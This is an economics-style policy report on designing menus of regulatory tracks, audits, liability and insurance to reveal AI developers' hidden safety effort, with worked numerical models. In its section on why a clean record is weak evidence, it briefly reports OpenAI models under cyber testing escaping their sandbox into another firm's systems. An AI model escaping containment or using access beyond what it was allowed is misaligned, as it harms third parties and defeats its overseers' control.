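# Screening menus that make AI developers reveal their safety effort

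## The problem: safety effort that a regulator cannot see

A screening menu is a set of packages, each combining obligations and rewards, from which regulated firms choose. The designer sets the packages so that firms will choose differently depending on something it cannot observe, and it learns from their choices what it could not have learned by asking. Insurers have long sold policies on this principle. This report is about whether a government could use such a menu to find out which AI developers, the companies that build large general-purpose AI systems, work hard to make those systems safe.

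A government has reason to want to know how much effort AI developers put into safety. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of auditing regimes in nine high-risk industries, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) point out that firms developing advanced AI may severely harm third parties who never agreed to bear that harm. A company that would bear only part of the harm has less reason to prevent it than one that would bear all of it. Yet every developer gains by claiming to take great care, whether or not it does, so the claim alone is weak evidence of its effort.

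### What safety effort consists of, and what outsiders see of it

Safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and time a developer devotes to making its systems safe. Some of it goes into testing, where specialists spend weeks trying to get a new model to assist a cyberattack or bypass its restrictions while the model brings in no revenue. Some goes into security, to stop people from stealing the model or tampering with it. Research on keeping AI systems under control requires salaries and time on scarce chips that could otherwise train the next product. A developer can also postpone a release or pause a training run until its safeguards are adequate.

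Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes an August 2026 announcement by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said a new monitoring system had increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%. The company had also stopped reinforcement-learning training (trial and error, with rewards for desired outcomes) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. All of this comes from OpenAI's own blog post. The monitoring covers only the riskiest work, so the 20% figure does not show what share of the company's whole budget monitoring takes. Figures on staff can be just as indirect. For example, a former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left by August 2024.

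Outsiders ordinarily learn about a developer's safety work from the documents it publishes. Safety frameworks set out the dangerous capabilities that would oblige the developer to add safeguards, and reports on individual models describe the tests it ran and the results. Outsiders also learn from incidents, when something goes wrong in public or a company discloses it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent inspection of the leading developers, explains why this information is not enough. It rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell whether the result holds more generally or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. When a developer does let outsiders see more, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing and scope of their work and what they publish.

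In this report, a "deep audit" is an inspection with enough access to non-public records, staff and systems to judge a developer's effort and not only its paperwork. Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this. Their auditors would see how a company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff, with graded levels of assurance depending on how much the auditors must take on trust. Such audits are not cheap; if they were, a regulator could run them on every developer and would not need a menu. Stein and colleagues expect the cost of verifying developers' claims to be high, and suggest that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for the job, an estimate they call a rough first approximation.

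### Why a clean record is weak evidence

A regulator that judged developers by their results instead of inspecting them would learn slowly, because severe accidents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer has a 5% chance of a severe accident in any year and a diligent one has a 1% chance. The probability of five years without a severe accident is 0.95⁵, about 77%, for the careless developer and 0.99⁵, about 95%, for the diligent one. If the regulator initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careless or diligent, then after five accident-free years it should put the chance that the developer is diligent at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.77), or 55%. It would need more than 53 accident-free years to reach 90%.

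An accident is far more informative (on the same numbers, it makes the odds five to one that the developer is careless), but it comes too late to prevent the harm. The threat of punishment afterwards may not deter carelessness enough either, because limited liability caps fines and damages at what the firm owns, and a severe accident could cost more than that.

Smaller incidents are more frequent and harder to interpret. Constantin recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for offensive cyber skills escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. That is evidence of a failure, but a company that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents than one that does not. A regulator that only counted disclosed incidents could therefore mark down the developer that tries harder.

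### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

One developer has promised a specific amount of safety effort. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by cofounder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it was dedicating computing power to the problem: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." It did not say how the 20% would be measured or name an outside party to check it.

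In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, days after both leaders had left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. The team drew on an ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. An April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, cites four people who worked on or closely with the team and who say that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher adds that most of this was on the oldest and worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profit-making work. Tech Brew repeats the 1–2% figure, but from the same article.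 The anonymous sources of 2024 and 2026 may also overlap, so the two reports may not be independent.

Even with the leaks, it is hard to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a token 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, nobody could have shown a breach before the fourth year. The percentages are also hard to compare, because the pledge was a share of the computing power secured by July 2023, while the later figure is a share of "the company's compute". If OpenAI's total had tripled in the meantime (a made-up multiple), 5% of the old stock each year would have been about 1.7% of the new one, which is inside the reported range.

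The purpose of the computing power also changed. Five senators asked about the pledge in the first question of a letter to OpenAI (U.S. Senate, 2024). According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), the company answered that it would keep its promise of 20% for "safety-related research" over multiple years. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the pledge as a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reproduces. The original announcement leaves some room for this, since OpenAI said in it that it expected "many teams to contribute", but its subject was superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety efforts in general.

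The better evidence against OpenAI is what insiders reported at the time. Leike wrote on resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The *New Yorker* reports that when he complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Outsiders could check that the team existed, that it published a paper in December 2023, and that its leaders left, but not how many chips it was allocated, which was all that OpenAI had promised. Insiders could have told them, but Kahn describes exit agreements under which former staff could lose vested equity for criticising the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was fixing it.

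### Hidden type and hidden effort

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, Fryer argues that regulation is difficult because of what a regulator often cannot observe about a firm, including its "true costs" and its "day-to-day behavior". Hidden costs and hidden behavior are separate problems that call for different tools.

A developer's type is a lasting private trait, here mainly how costly safety effort is to it. For example, two companies might face the same order to monitor their training runs. One designed its systems with monitoring in mind and can comply within a week, while the other must rebuild its software and take chips away from a product it needs to sell. Each company knows which it is but the regulator does not, which is why economists call this a hidden type. The low-cost developer is called "diligent" here and the high-cost one "careless", although a careless developer in this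 sense may mean well.

Hidden effort is the safety work a developer then does, whatever its type. When OpenAI's managers refused a request for chips in a given quarter, they made a decision about effort that no outsider saw. A menu can get a low-cost developer to reveal its type, but someone still has to check afterwards that the developer does the work it signed up for.

Kahn's account also gives a reason to doubt that a company's cost of safety effort is lasting. Five of his sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when the board fired and then reinstated Altman, and Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, lost his influence. Another source disagreed, saying the trouble had been there from the start. If the five are right, the cost can change within weeks, and a company's choice from a menu may be poor evidence of its cost months later.

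### How a menu sorts drivers, and how it might sort developers

Car insurance is a simple example of the mechanism. An insurer offers two policies. The first costs $900 a year and covers every accident in full. The second costs $500, but the driver pays the first $2,000 of any damage (the deductible). A careful driver with a 10% chance of an accident expects to pay $500 + 0.10 × $2,000 = $700 under the second policy, so she chooses it. A careless driver with a 30% chance would expect to pay $500 + 0.30 × $2,000 = $1,100 under the second policy, so he chooses the first. The insurer can therefore tell the two drivers apart by their choices, without watching them drive.

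Each package in a regulatory menu is called a track. Separation means that different types choose different tracks. If they pool, which means choosing the same track, the regulator learns nothing from the choice. The two insurance policies separate the drivers because they are incentive compatible, meaning that each type does best by choosing the package meant for it. The policies must also satisfy a participation constraint, because a driver can go to another insurer. Likewise, a developer must be no worse off on its track than if it stayed out of the scheme or left the jurisdiction.

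In the example, each extra dollar of deductible costs the careful driver 10 cents on average and the careless one 30 cents, at every level of the deductible. This satisfies single crossing, the condition that each additional unit of an obligation always costs one type more than the other. Without it, a menu may not separate the two types, and it should not be assumed to hold for AI. An obligation to spend computing power on monitoring could violate it if a careless large company has spare chips and a diligent small one has none.

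Separating the types of developer also costs the regulator money. Suppose that meeting a safety standard costs a diligent developer $10 million and a careless one $30 million, and that the regulator offers $30 million so that the careless one will take part. The diligent developer can pose as high-cost, take the $30 million and keep $20 million of it. To prevent this, the regulator must leave the low-cost type a surplus, called an information rent.

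### The instruments, and the question in testable form

A regulator that wants to tell diligent developers from careless ones can write a menu and let developers choose from it. Fryer has proposed a menu with two tracks for AI. Alternatively, a developer can move first by sending a costly signal, which is an act that is worthwhile for a diligent developer but not for a careless one. The 20% pledge was not a costly signal, because announcing it cost almost nothing and brought immediate benefits. Leike told *The New Yorker* that it had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The remaining instrument is verification on request, in which a developer asks for an audit, and usually pays for it, to prove its diligence.

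The menu can be stated in a few symbols. A developer on the favourable track receives a reward R, such as faster approvals, and must meet a standard at cost c, which is low for the diligent type and high for the careless one. The regulator audits it with probability p. An audit exposes a developer that fell short with probability d, the detection rate, and wrongly condemns one that did not with probability f, the false-alarm rate. Either way the condemned developer pays a penalty F. If the ordinary track is worth zero to everyone, and a developer keeps R even when it has to pay F, the types part when:

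- R − c − p·f·F > 0 at the low c, so that the diligent developer joins and does the work;
- R − c − p·f·F < 0 at the high c, so that the careless developer does not find it worth joining to do the same;
- R − p·d·F < 0, so that nobody gains by joining and skipping the work.

If only the second condition fails, a regulator need not worry much, because both types would meet the standard, though their choices would reveal nothing. A failure of the third is worse, because careless developers could collect the reward and the good reputation that comes with it. The empirical question is therefore whether any reward R satisfies all three conditions at once. The answer depends on how much c differs between developers, how many deep audits a regulator can afford, how often those audits are wrong, and how large a penalty a developer can pay.

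## Theory of self-selection: when a menu separates developers

Economists developed the theory of menus for regulated firms in the 1980s, mainly thinking of monopolies such as water and electricity companies. A regulator that wants to hold down a monopoly's price without bankrupting it needs to know the firm's costs, but the firm gains by overstating them. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) works out the best policy for a regulator that knows how much customers would buy at each price but never sees the firm's costs. The regulator announces in advance the price it will set and the subsidy it will pay for each cost the firm might report, so reporting a cost is the same as choosing a package from a menu. It picks the prices and subsidies so that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by lying.

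Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a version in which the cost per unit is either low or high. A firm that reports the low cost must sell at that cost, while one that reports the high cost must charge φ/(1 − φ) × (1 − α) × Δ more than the high cost. Here φ is the probability that the firm has the low cost, Δ is the gap between the two costs, and α is the weight the regulator gives to a dollar of profit relative to a dollar for customers.

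For example, suppose the two costs are $4 and $6, equally likely, and the regulator gives profit no weight. The low-cost firm then sells at $4 and the high-cost firm at $8. The extra $2 above the high-cost firm's cost reduces its sales even though it has told the truth, but it also makes lying less profitable for a low-cost firm. A low-cost firm that posed as a high-cost one would gain $2 on every unit it sold. If customers would buy 40 units at $6 and 20 at $8, the higher price cuts this gain, which is also the low-cost firm's information rent, from $80 to $40.

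Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, changed the model so that the regulator observes the firm's final cost, but not its natural efficiency or how hard it worked to lower that cost. A cost of $90 million could come from a firm that would have spent $100 million without that work, or from a less efficient firm that would have spent $110 million but worked harder. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a summary of his prize-winning work in economics, lists three constraints on the contract: participation, incentive compatibility, and a reason for the firm to work once it has signed.

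The best menu offers different ways of splitting the firm's costs with the government. An efficient firm chooses something close to a fixed price, because it expects to save a lot and will keep what it saves. A less efficient firm chooses to have the government bear part of its costs, so it has less reason to economise. In Armstrong and Sappington's two-type version, the efficient firm works as hard as it would if the regulator knew everything, while the inefficient firm's costs end up too high. The regulator accepts this for the same reason it sets the $8 price.

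### Two developers and two tracks

The same reasoning applies to safety effort. In a simple model, a regulator can verify a developer's effort e, values it at e, and pays the developer t. Effort costs the developer θe²/2, where θ is 1 for a diligent developer and 2 for a careless one. The regulator thinks the two types are equally likely.

If the regulator knew each developer's type, it would ask for effort up to the point where one more unit costs as much as it is worth. The diligent developer would supply e = 1 for a payment of 1/2, and the careless one would supply e = 1/2 for a payment of 1/4. Each payment would exactly cover the developer's costs. These two offers fail as a menu because the diligent developer would receive 1/4 on the careless developer's track for work that costs it only 1/8, so both would choose that track.

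The best menu is a demanding track (e = 1, t = 5/9) and a lenient one (e = 1/3, t = 1/9). Each developer's payment minus its cost comes to:

| | Demanding track | Lenient track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diligent developer (θ = 1) | 5/9 − 1/2 = 1/18 | 1/9 − 1/18 = 1/18 |
| Careless developer (θ = 2) | 5/9 − 1 = −4/9 | 1/9 − 1/9 = 0 |

The careless developer prefers the lenient track, where it breaks even. The diligent developer does equally well on both, and economists assume that it then takes the track meant for it (a regulator could add a small payment to that track to make sure). The diligent developer's surplus of 1/18 is its information rent.

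The regulator lowers the careless developer's standard from 1/2 to 1/3 to make posing as careless less attractive to a diligent developer. A diligent developer that poses as careless gains e²/2 when the lenient standard is e, so the regulator has to let it gain the same amount on the demanding track. Lowering the standard to 1/3 reduces the regulator's net benefit by 1/36 when it meets a careless developer, but raises it by 5/72, two and a half times as much, when it meets a diligent one. Lowering the standard further would lose more in effort than it saves. The menu gives the regulator an average net benefit of 1/3, compared with 1/4 from the best single offer.

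This result is uncomfortable for AI safety because the regulator deliberately asks for less effort where there is already too little. The best lenient standard also falls as diligent developers become more common, and would be only 1/11 if nine developers in ten were diligent. But the result assumes that a unit of effort is worth the same from either developer and that a dollar of rent is a dollar wasted, and a government need not accept either assumption. If the careless developer's missing effort could lead to a disaster, the government should keep the lenient standard at 1/2 and pay the diligent developer a rent of 1/8. In this example, that lowers the regulator's average net benefit only from 1/3 to 5/16, which seems a small loss.

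Real developers also have more than one kind of cost. A company might find it cheap to secure its models against theft but expensive to test them. Armstrong and Sappington analyze a monopoly with two products, each of which may have a low or a high cost, giving four types of firm instead of two. The regulator can treat each product separately when the two costs tend to be high or low together. Otherwise, the best menu links the products, and a firm that claims high costs on both faces a larger distortion than one that claims a high cost on only one. A menu for AI that covered both security and testing would therefore need more than two tracks, and the regulator would need to know how the costs are related.

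### What the regulator has to see

The two-track menu works only because the regulator can verify e. Otherwise the careless developer would also take the demanding track, do nothing and keep the payment of 5/9. This is the third condition set out earlier, with the payment as the reward R.

Less diligent developers are therefore tempted to claim that they are diligent, whereas in the monopoly models efficient firms are tempted to claim high costs. Baron and Besanko (1984) added audits to such a model in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* and found that the best policy was to audit firms that reported high costs. An AI regulator would instead have to audit developers that claim to be diligent.

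In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator does not need to verify effort because it sees the result. A company's costs appear in its accounts every year, and working harder lowers them. The result of safety effort is a change in the harm that AI systems cause, and for catastrophes a regulator would have almost nothing to observe. On the illustrative odds used earlier, a contract that paid for accident-free years would pay the careless developer in 95 years out of 100. Paying for a low number of reported incidents instead would penalise developers that monitor their systems closely.

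Limited liability makes it even harder for a menu to separate developers. Suppose the regulator sees only whether an accident has happened, and cannot take money from a developer that has had one. A contract is then little more than a bonus for an accident-free year, and developers of both types will choose the larger bonus. Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, cites a more general result by Gottlieb and Moreira, who found that a single contract is always at least as good as a menu for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, under an assumption about which patterns of outcomes are possible. In Liu's model, the agent has more freedom over the outcomes it produces, and a menu sometimes does better because the principal can restrict the range of results that each contract rewards. That requires outcomes that vary by degree, as costs and output do, so the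 principal has very little to restrict when it sees only whether a catastrophe has happened.

Laffont and Tirole's model shows that a regulator can deal with hidden type and hidden effort together when it can regularly measure results. Without such a measure, an AI regulator has to use the simpler two-track menu and learn about effort from audits. The model therefore gives less support to a menu for AI than its reputation might suggest.

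### When the government cannot pay

Both of the classic models let the government pay the firm. A legislature may be unwilling or not allowed to pay some of the richest companies in the world to be careful. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, point to the EU's tight limits on state aid, under which the dominant ferry operator between Corsica and the mainland had to repay €220 million. They rework Baron and Myerson's model for a regulator that can tax but not subsidise.

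Such a regulator can reward a firm only by not taxing it. Under the policy that Wei and Zou find best in many cases, a firm pays no tax as long as its price stays below a benchmark, and a tax that rises with the price above it. Firms with low costs set their own price or charge the benchmark, firms with middling costs charge the benchmark, and firms with high costs charge more and pay the tax. The regulator therefore cannot tell the firms at the benchmark apart. In some markets the regulator does best not to intervene, because taxing high prices would lose more in sales than it gained. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, rule out taxes as well, and give conditions under which the best remaining policy is a price cap, which applies the same rule to every firm.

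An AI regulator without a budget for rewards would have to offer faster approvals or fewer reporting duties instead. These cost the government little and may be worth a great deal to a company racing to release its next model. But they are hard to adjust finely, and a regulator can only remove burdens it has imposed. If the ordinary track already imposes few burdens, removing them may not be enough to make the demanding track worth joining for a diligent developer.

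### Fryer's two versions of a menu for AI

In the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026, the Harvard economist Fryer proposed letting AI firms sort themselves by choosing between two tracks. His menu does not depend on payments. He objects to rules that treat all companies alike, and says he is working with companies, which he does not name, that have given up hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, although the algorithms chose more on merit than people did.

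Fryer describes the sorting twice, in opposite ways. In the first description, the safe firm chooses strict liability, which makes it pay for any harm its systems cause, even if it was not at fault, and the risky firm prefers government oversight. In the second, the safe firm accepts a certified auditor in exchange for lighter rules, and the risky firm chooses strict liability to avoid the auditor. "Safe" and "risky" refer to how likely a firm is to cause harm, not how much safety effort costs it, but firms with lower costs should be safer if they make more effort.

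Each version can work. If an accident does $1,000 million of harm, and the yearly chance of one is 1% for the safe firm and 10% for the risky firm, their expected yearly liabilities are $10 million and $100 million. The table adds illustrative costs for oversight and an audit, and shows expected liability if a firm can pay at most $300 million in damages (all figures in millions of dollars).

| | Liability, damages of 1,000 | Liability, damages of at most 300 | Flat oversight | Audit |
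| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe firm | 10 | 3 | 50 | 5 |
| Risky firm | 100 | 30 | 50 | 200 |

Under full damages, liability costs the safe firm 10 and the risky firm 100. If the alternative is oversight at a flat cost of 50, the safe firm chooses liability and the risky firm chooses oversight. If the alternative is the audit, which costs the safe firm 5 and the risky firm 200, the safe firm chooses the audit and the risky firm chooses liability. The firms separate in both cases, but choosing liability indicates a safe firm in the first and a risky firm in the second.

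Each firm's choice depends on how much more each option costs a risky firm than a safe one. The difference is 90 for liability, zero for flat oversight and 195 for the audit, so the risky firm chooses flat oversight over liability but avoids the audit. A government would have to know these differences to interpret a firm's choice, and they can change. If companies learned to prepare for the audit, so that it cost the safe firm 30 and the risky firm 80, the safe firm would switch to liability and the risky firm to the audit. A government that still assumed audited firms were safe would then misclassify both.

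Once the firms have sorted themselves, the first version puts oversight on the risky firm, where it is needed, while the second sends auditors to the safe firm and leaves the risky one to the courts. The second arrangement may be good enough for harms that a company can pay for, but it is bad for catastrophes unless the government treats the choice of liability as a warning and inspects those firms anyway. Firms would then have less reason to choose liability.

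### Damages that a firm cannot pay

If damages are limited to 300, both versions fail. Expected liability drops to 3 for the safe firm and 30 for the risky one. Both firms then prefer liability to oversight, which costs 50, and to the audit, which costs the safe firm 5 and the risky firm 200. Because both choose liability, the government can't tell which firm is risky, and the risky firm expects to pay only 30 a year for harm that averages 100. With these numbers, each version works only if a firm can pay more than 500, half the harm of an accident.

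A regulator that knew about the cap could adjust the menu. In the first version, it would have to cut the cost of oversight from 50 to between 3 and 30, and oversight that cheap may not find much. The second version is easier to repair. A reward R of just over 2 for accepting the audit would bring back the safe firm, and the risky firm would not accept the audit for any reward below 170. This version is also more robust because it uses the audit to separate the firms and relies less on damages. But the audit must cost the risky firm far more than the safe one, which happens only if it finds what the risky firm is hiding and the firm can pay the penalty.

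The usual remedy for limited liability is compulsory insurance. If every firm on the liability track had to buy cover for the full 1,000, an insurer that could judge them correctly would charge premiums of about 10 and 100, which would restore the original figures. An insurer that could not tell the firms apart, and expected equal numbers of each, would have to charge both about 55. In the first version both firms would then choose oversight at 50, and the menu would fail again. In the second version the safe firm would still choose the audit, so the menu would separate the firms for the insurer. With only risky firms left to insure, the insurer would raise the premium towards 100, and the risky firm would pay it to avoid an audit that costs 200.

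A firm whose insurer pays for accidents has less reason to avoid them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that insurers reduce harm only when their own efforts outweigh this effect. They can leave part of the loss with the firm, price each firm's risk separately, monitor the firm, or refuse to cover it. Trout sees considerable potential for insurers to reduce harm from the leading AI developers but does not expect the market to realise it unaided. He proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, preferably with one specialised insurer or a mutual owned by the developers, and a ban on firms insuring themselves through a wholly owned subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he says that it did not fund the research. A single insurer that covered only a few developers could study each of them closely, but this would be very similar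 to a deep audit, and it would still be unclear what such audits can find.

### Developers that do not know their own type

A menu can reveal only what a developer knows about itself. Armstrong and Sappington note that regulated firms are often unsure what costs they can achieve, and the problem is likely to be worse for a company building systems nobody has built before. The two-track menu is very sensitive to such doubt. A developer that thought itself equally likely to be diligent or careless would expect to lose 7/36 on the demanding track and to gain 1/36 on the lenient one. Any doubt at all would lead a developer to choose the lenient track, because even one that is certain of its low costs is only just willing to take the demanding track. If the regulator added 1/9 to the payment on the demanding track, every developer at least 75% sure that it is diligent would choose that track,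 and the careless developer would still stay away.

With full damages, a firm that thinks it is equally likely to be safe or risky chooses from the Fryer menus as a risky firm would. It expects to pay 55 under liability, so in the first version it takes oversight at 50. In the second, it expects the audit to cost 102.5, so it takes liability, where nobody inspects it or helps it find out which type it is.

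Fryer would give such companies a provisional track. Firms that know they are risky might then claim to be unsure, but the regulator can prevent this by making the track more costly for risky firms than for safe ones. In the first version, it could cost a safe firm 20 and a risky one 60. An unsure firm would expect to pay 40 and would join. A firm that knew it was risky would prefer ordinary oversight at 50, and a firm that knew it was safe would prefer liability at 10. Flat fees and fixed waiting periods would not separate the firms, because they burden every firm equally. Close monitoring could, if it uncovered problems that the risky firm then had to fix.

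Overconfidence is a harder problem than doubt, because an overconfident developer will not ask for a provisional track. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in an industry with many young, venture-backed companies. In the first version, a risky firm that believed it had a 1% chance of an accident would choose liability, and the government would mistake it for a safe one until the accident happened. In the second version, the firm would invite the auditor in, and the auditor might discover the error. This seems the best argument for the second version, since a developer that is wrong about its own systems may be at least as dangerous as one that lies about them.

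### Leaving the jurisdiction

In the classic models, the regulator makes an offer and the firm accepts it or closes down. Armstrong and Sappington say that theorists usually adopt this assumption "for technical convenience rather than for realism". But an AI developer can also move its headquarters or its training runs, or keep a new model out of one country. Suppose leaving costs either of Fryer's firms 40. The safe firm stays, because one track costs it 10 or less. The risky firm leaves, because its cheapest track costs 50 in the first version and 100 in the second.

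In one sense the menu would still have worked, since every firm that stayed would be safe. That would be satisfactory for a local harm such as a polluted river, but much less so for an AI system that people can use or steal from anywhere. The country could instead apply the menu to every company that sells there, wherever it is based, so that leaving means giving up those customers. The risky firm would then stay if leaving cost it more than 50 in the first version or 100 in the second. Leaving would probably cost that much only if the market were large, and even then the menu would not apply to a developer that sells nothing there.

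When diligent developers can leave more easily, the regulator must give them more, but this can also remove its reason to lower the standard for careless ones. In the two-track example, suppose leaving is worth 1/6 to the diligent developer and nothing to the careless one. The regulator must then give the diligent developer 1/6 to keep it in the country, which is more than the 1/8 needed to keep it honest when the lenient standard is 1/2. Lowering that standard to 1/3 would no longer reduce what the regulator must give, so it might as well ask the careless developer for the full 1/2.

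### After the first choice: the ratchet effect

A developer that takes the demanding track reveals that its costs are low, so the next year the regulator can ask for the same effort and pay only what it costs. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and a firm that expects it has a reason to hide its efficiency from the start. Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018) adds that firms may hold back from becoming more efficient at all. An AI developer might keep quiet about a cheaper way to monitor its models, or never look for one.

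In the two-track example, a regulator that makes no promises about later years will use what it learns in the first year to offer each developer the terms it would have offered had it known the developer's type. A developer that chose the demanding track then gets e = 1 for a payment of 1/2 and earns nothing. One that chose the lenient track gets e = 1/2 for 1/4, which would earn a diligent developer 1/8 a year. To keep diligent developers on the demanding track, the regulator has to add 1/8 to that track's first-year payment for each later year (ignoring interest). With one later year, the payment rises from 5/9 to 49/72, or about 0.68.

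With four later years, the payment rises to 19/18, and the menu fails because a careless developer now gains by choosing the full standard. It can meet that standard for one year at a cost of 1, collect 19/18 and leave. Laffont and Tirole call this the "take the money and run" strategy. Armstrong and Sappington explain that when the future matters this much, the regulator does better if the two types sometimes choose the same terms. When types vary continuously, no first-year menu can separate all of them.

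The regulator could solve this problem by committing never to use what it learns from a developer's choice. Its best policy would then be to offer the original menu every year, and the diligent developer's rent over five years would be 5/18, half of the 5/9 it would need without the commitment. A long-term contract that either side can enforce, but that both can agree to change, is not a strong enough commitment. Once a developer has chosen the lenient track, it and the regulator can both gain by raising its standard from 1/3 to 1/2 for a suitable payment. A diligent developer that expects this change has more to gain from posing as careless.

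The promise is especially hard for a government to make for AI, because it would be fixing standards for systems that do not yet exist. It could make a narrower promise through a statute that lets the regulator raise the standard on each track for all developers at once as the technology changes, but forbids it to tighten the terms for a particular developer because of the track that developer chose. This protection may be weak when there are only a few large developers, since the demanding track might have only two companies on it and a change to its standard would affect only them.

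## Theory of random audits: how often, on whom, with what penalty

A menu cannot separate developers unless someone checks that those on the demanding track do the work it requires. A regulator with few auditors cannot check everyone, so it must decide whom to audit, how often, and what penalty to impose on a developer that fails. Lenders and tax offices face the same decisions, which economists have studied since the 1970s.

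### Which claims to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that raises money from an investor for a project. Only the firm knows how much the project earns, unless the investor conducts a costly audit. The best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The firm promises a fixed payment and isn't audited if it pays, because it owes the same amount however much it earned. The investor audits only when the firm says it earned too little to pay in full, since only that claim could save the firm money.

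In Baron and Besanko's model, the regulator audits reports of high costs for the same reason, and orders the firm to refund customers if costs turn out lower than the report implied.

Audits in a menu for AI developers belong mainly on the favourable track, because a developer on the ordinary track has gained nothing by making a claim. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, reach a similar result for an authority that divides up something everyone wants and can audit only some of the claimants. The authority picks at random whom to audit, but only from those whose claims exceed a cutoff.

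Suppose there are ten developers, four of them diligent, and the regulator audits a quarter of those it covers each year. It needs one audit a year if it covers only the favourable track, and two or three if it covers everyone. It may still want to inspect the ordinary track, because developers there are more likely to cause harm and also have some rules to follow. Those audits would enforce the rules but would not expose anyone posing as diligent.

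Townsend first assumes that the investor always audits a firm that claims low earnings. He then shows that random audits can do better in an example with two possible levels of earnings. If an audit is certain, a firm that lies is clearly worse off, so the investor can audit somewhat less often without making lying worthwhile. With a harsh enough penalty, the frequency of audits can fall almost to zero.

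### How often to audit

In the conditions set out earlier, a developer kept its reward R even after failing an audit. It is more realistic to suppose that the regulator takes back the reward and also charges the penalty F, so that failing costs R + F. A careless developer that joins the favourable track and skips the work then expects R − pd(R + F). Joining is not worthwhile for it if

p ≥ R / [d(R + F)].

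A diligent developer that does the work can still fail because of a false alarm. It joins if

R − c − pf(R + F) ≥ 0.

Suppose that R is 40, F is 160, and c is 20 for the diligent developer and 60 for the careless one (all in millions of dollars). If an audit catches a shirking developer 80% of the time and wrongly fails a diligent one 5% of the time, p must be at least 40 / (0.8 × 200) = 0.25, so auditing one developer in four is enough. The diligent developer then gains 40 − 20 − 0.25 × 0.05 × 200 = 17.5 on average. The careless developer would gain nothing on average by joining and shirking, and would lose 22.5 by joining and doing the work, so it stays on the ordinary track.

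The table compares this case with a lower penalty and with worse audits.

| Penalty F | Detection rate d | False-alarm rate f | Lowest p that deters the careless developer | Highest p that the diligent developer accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 | no limit |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.625 | no limit |
| 160 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

If limited liability caps the penalty at 40, audits still work, but the regulator has to audit five developers in every eight instead of two, which is expensive. With the worse audits, no frequency works, because the regulator must audit at least 67% of the developers on the track to keep careless ones out, but the diligent ones leave once it audits more than 50%.

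A larger penalty would not solve this problem. At the lowest audit rate that deters shirking, a shirking developer expects to lose R. A diligent developer fails audits f/d times as often, so it expects to lose (f/d)R, whatever the penalty. It therefore joins only if R(1 − f/d) is at least c, which is 20 here. R(1 − f/d) is 37.5 with the better audits but 13.3 with the worse ones. Raising the reward to 60 would be just enough to bring the diligent developer back, but the regulator would then have to audit 91% of the track.

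Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyse both kinds of error in law enforcement generally. In their model, an audit rate and a penalty deter people in proportion to d − f, because deterrence depends on how much more a guilty person expects to lose than an innocent one. The value of d − f is 0.75 for the better audits in the table and 0.1 for the worse ones. An auditor that condemned diligent and careless developers equally often would deter nobody, however severe its penalties.

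Several other things affect the audit rate:

- Larger rewards attract more cheats. If R rises from 40 to 60 in the first row, p has to rise from 0.25 to 0.34. Baron and Besanko found that, in an important case, their regulator could set a firm's price without considering the audits that would follow. An AI regulator could not set R that way.
- A harsher ordinary track makes false claims more tempting. If audits and other duties on that track cost a careless developer 10, it will join the favourable track even at a loss of up to 10, and p has to rise to 0.31.
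- Developers can prepare for audits. If a careless developer can spend 5 on tidy records and rehearsed staff, and this cuts the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.5, p has to rise to 0.35.

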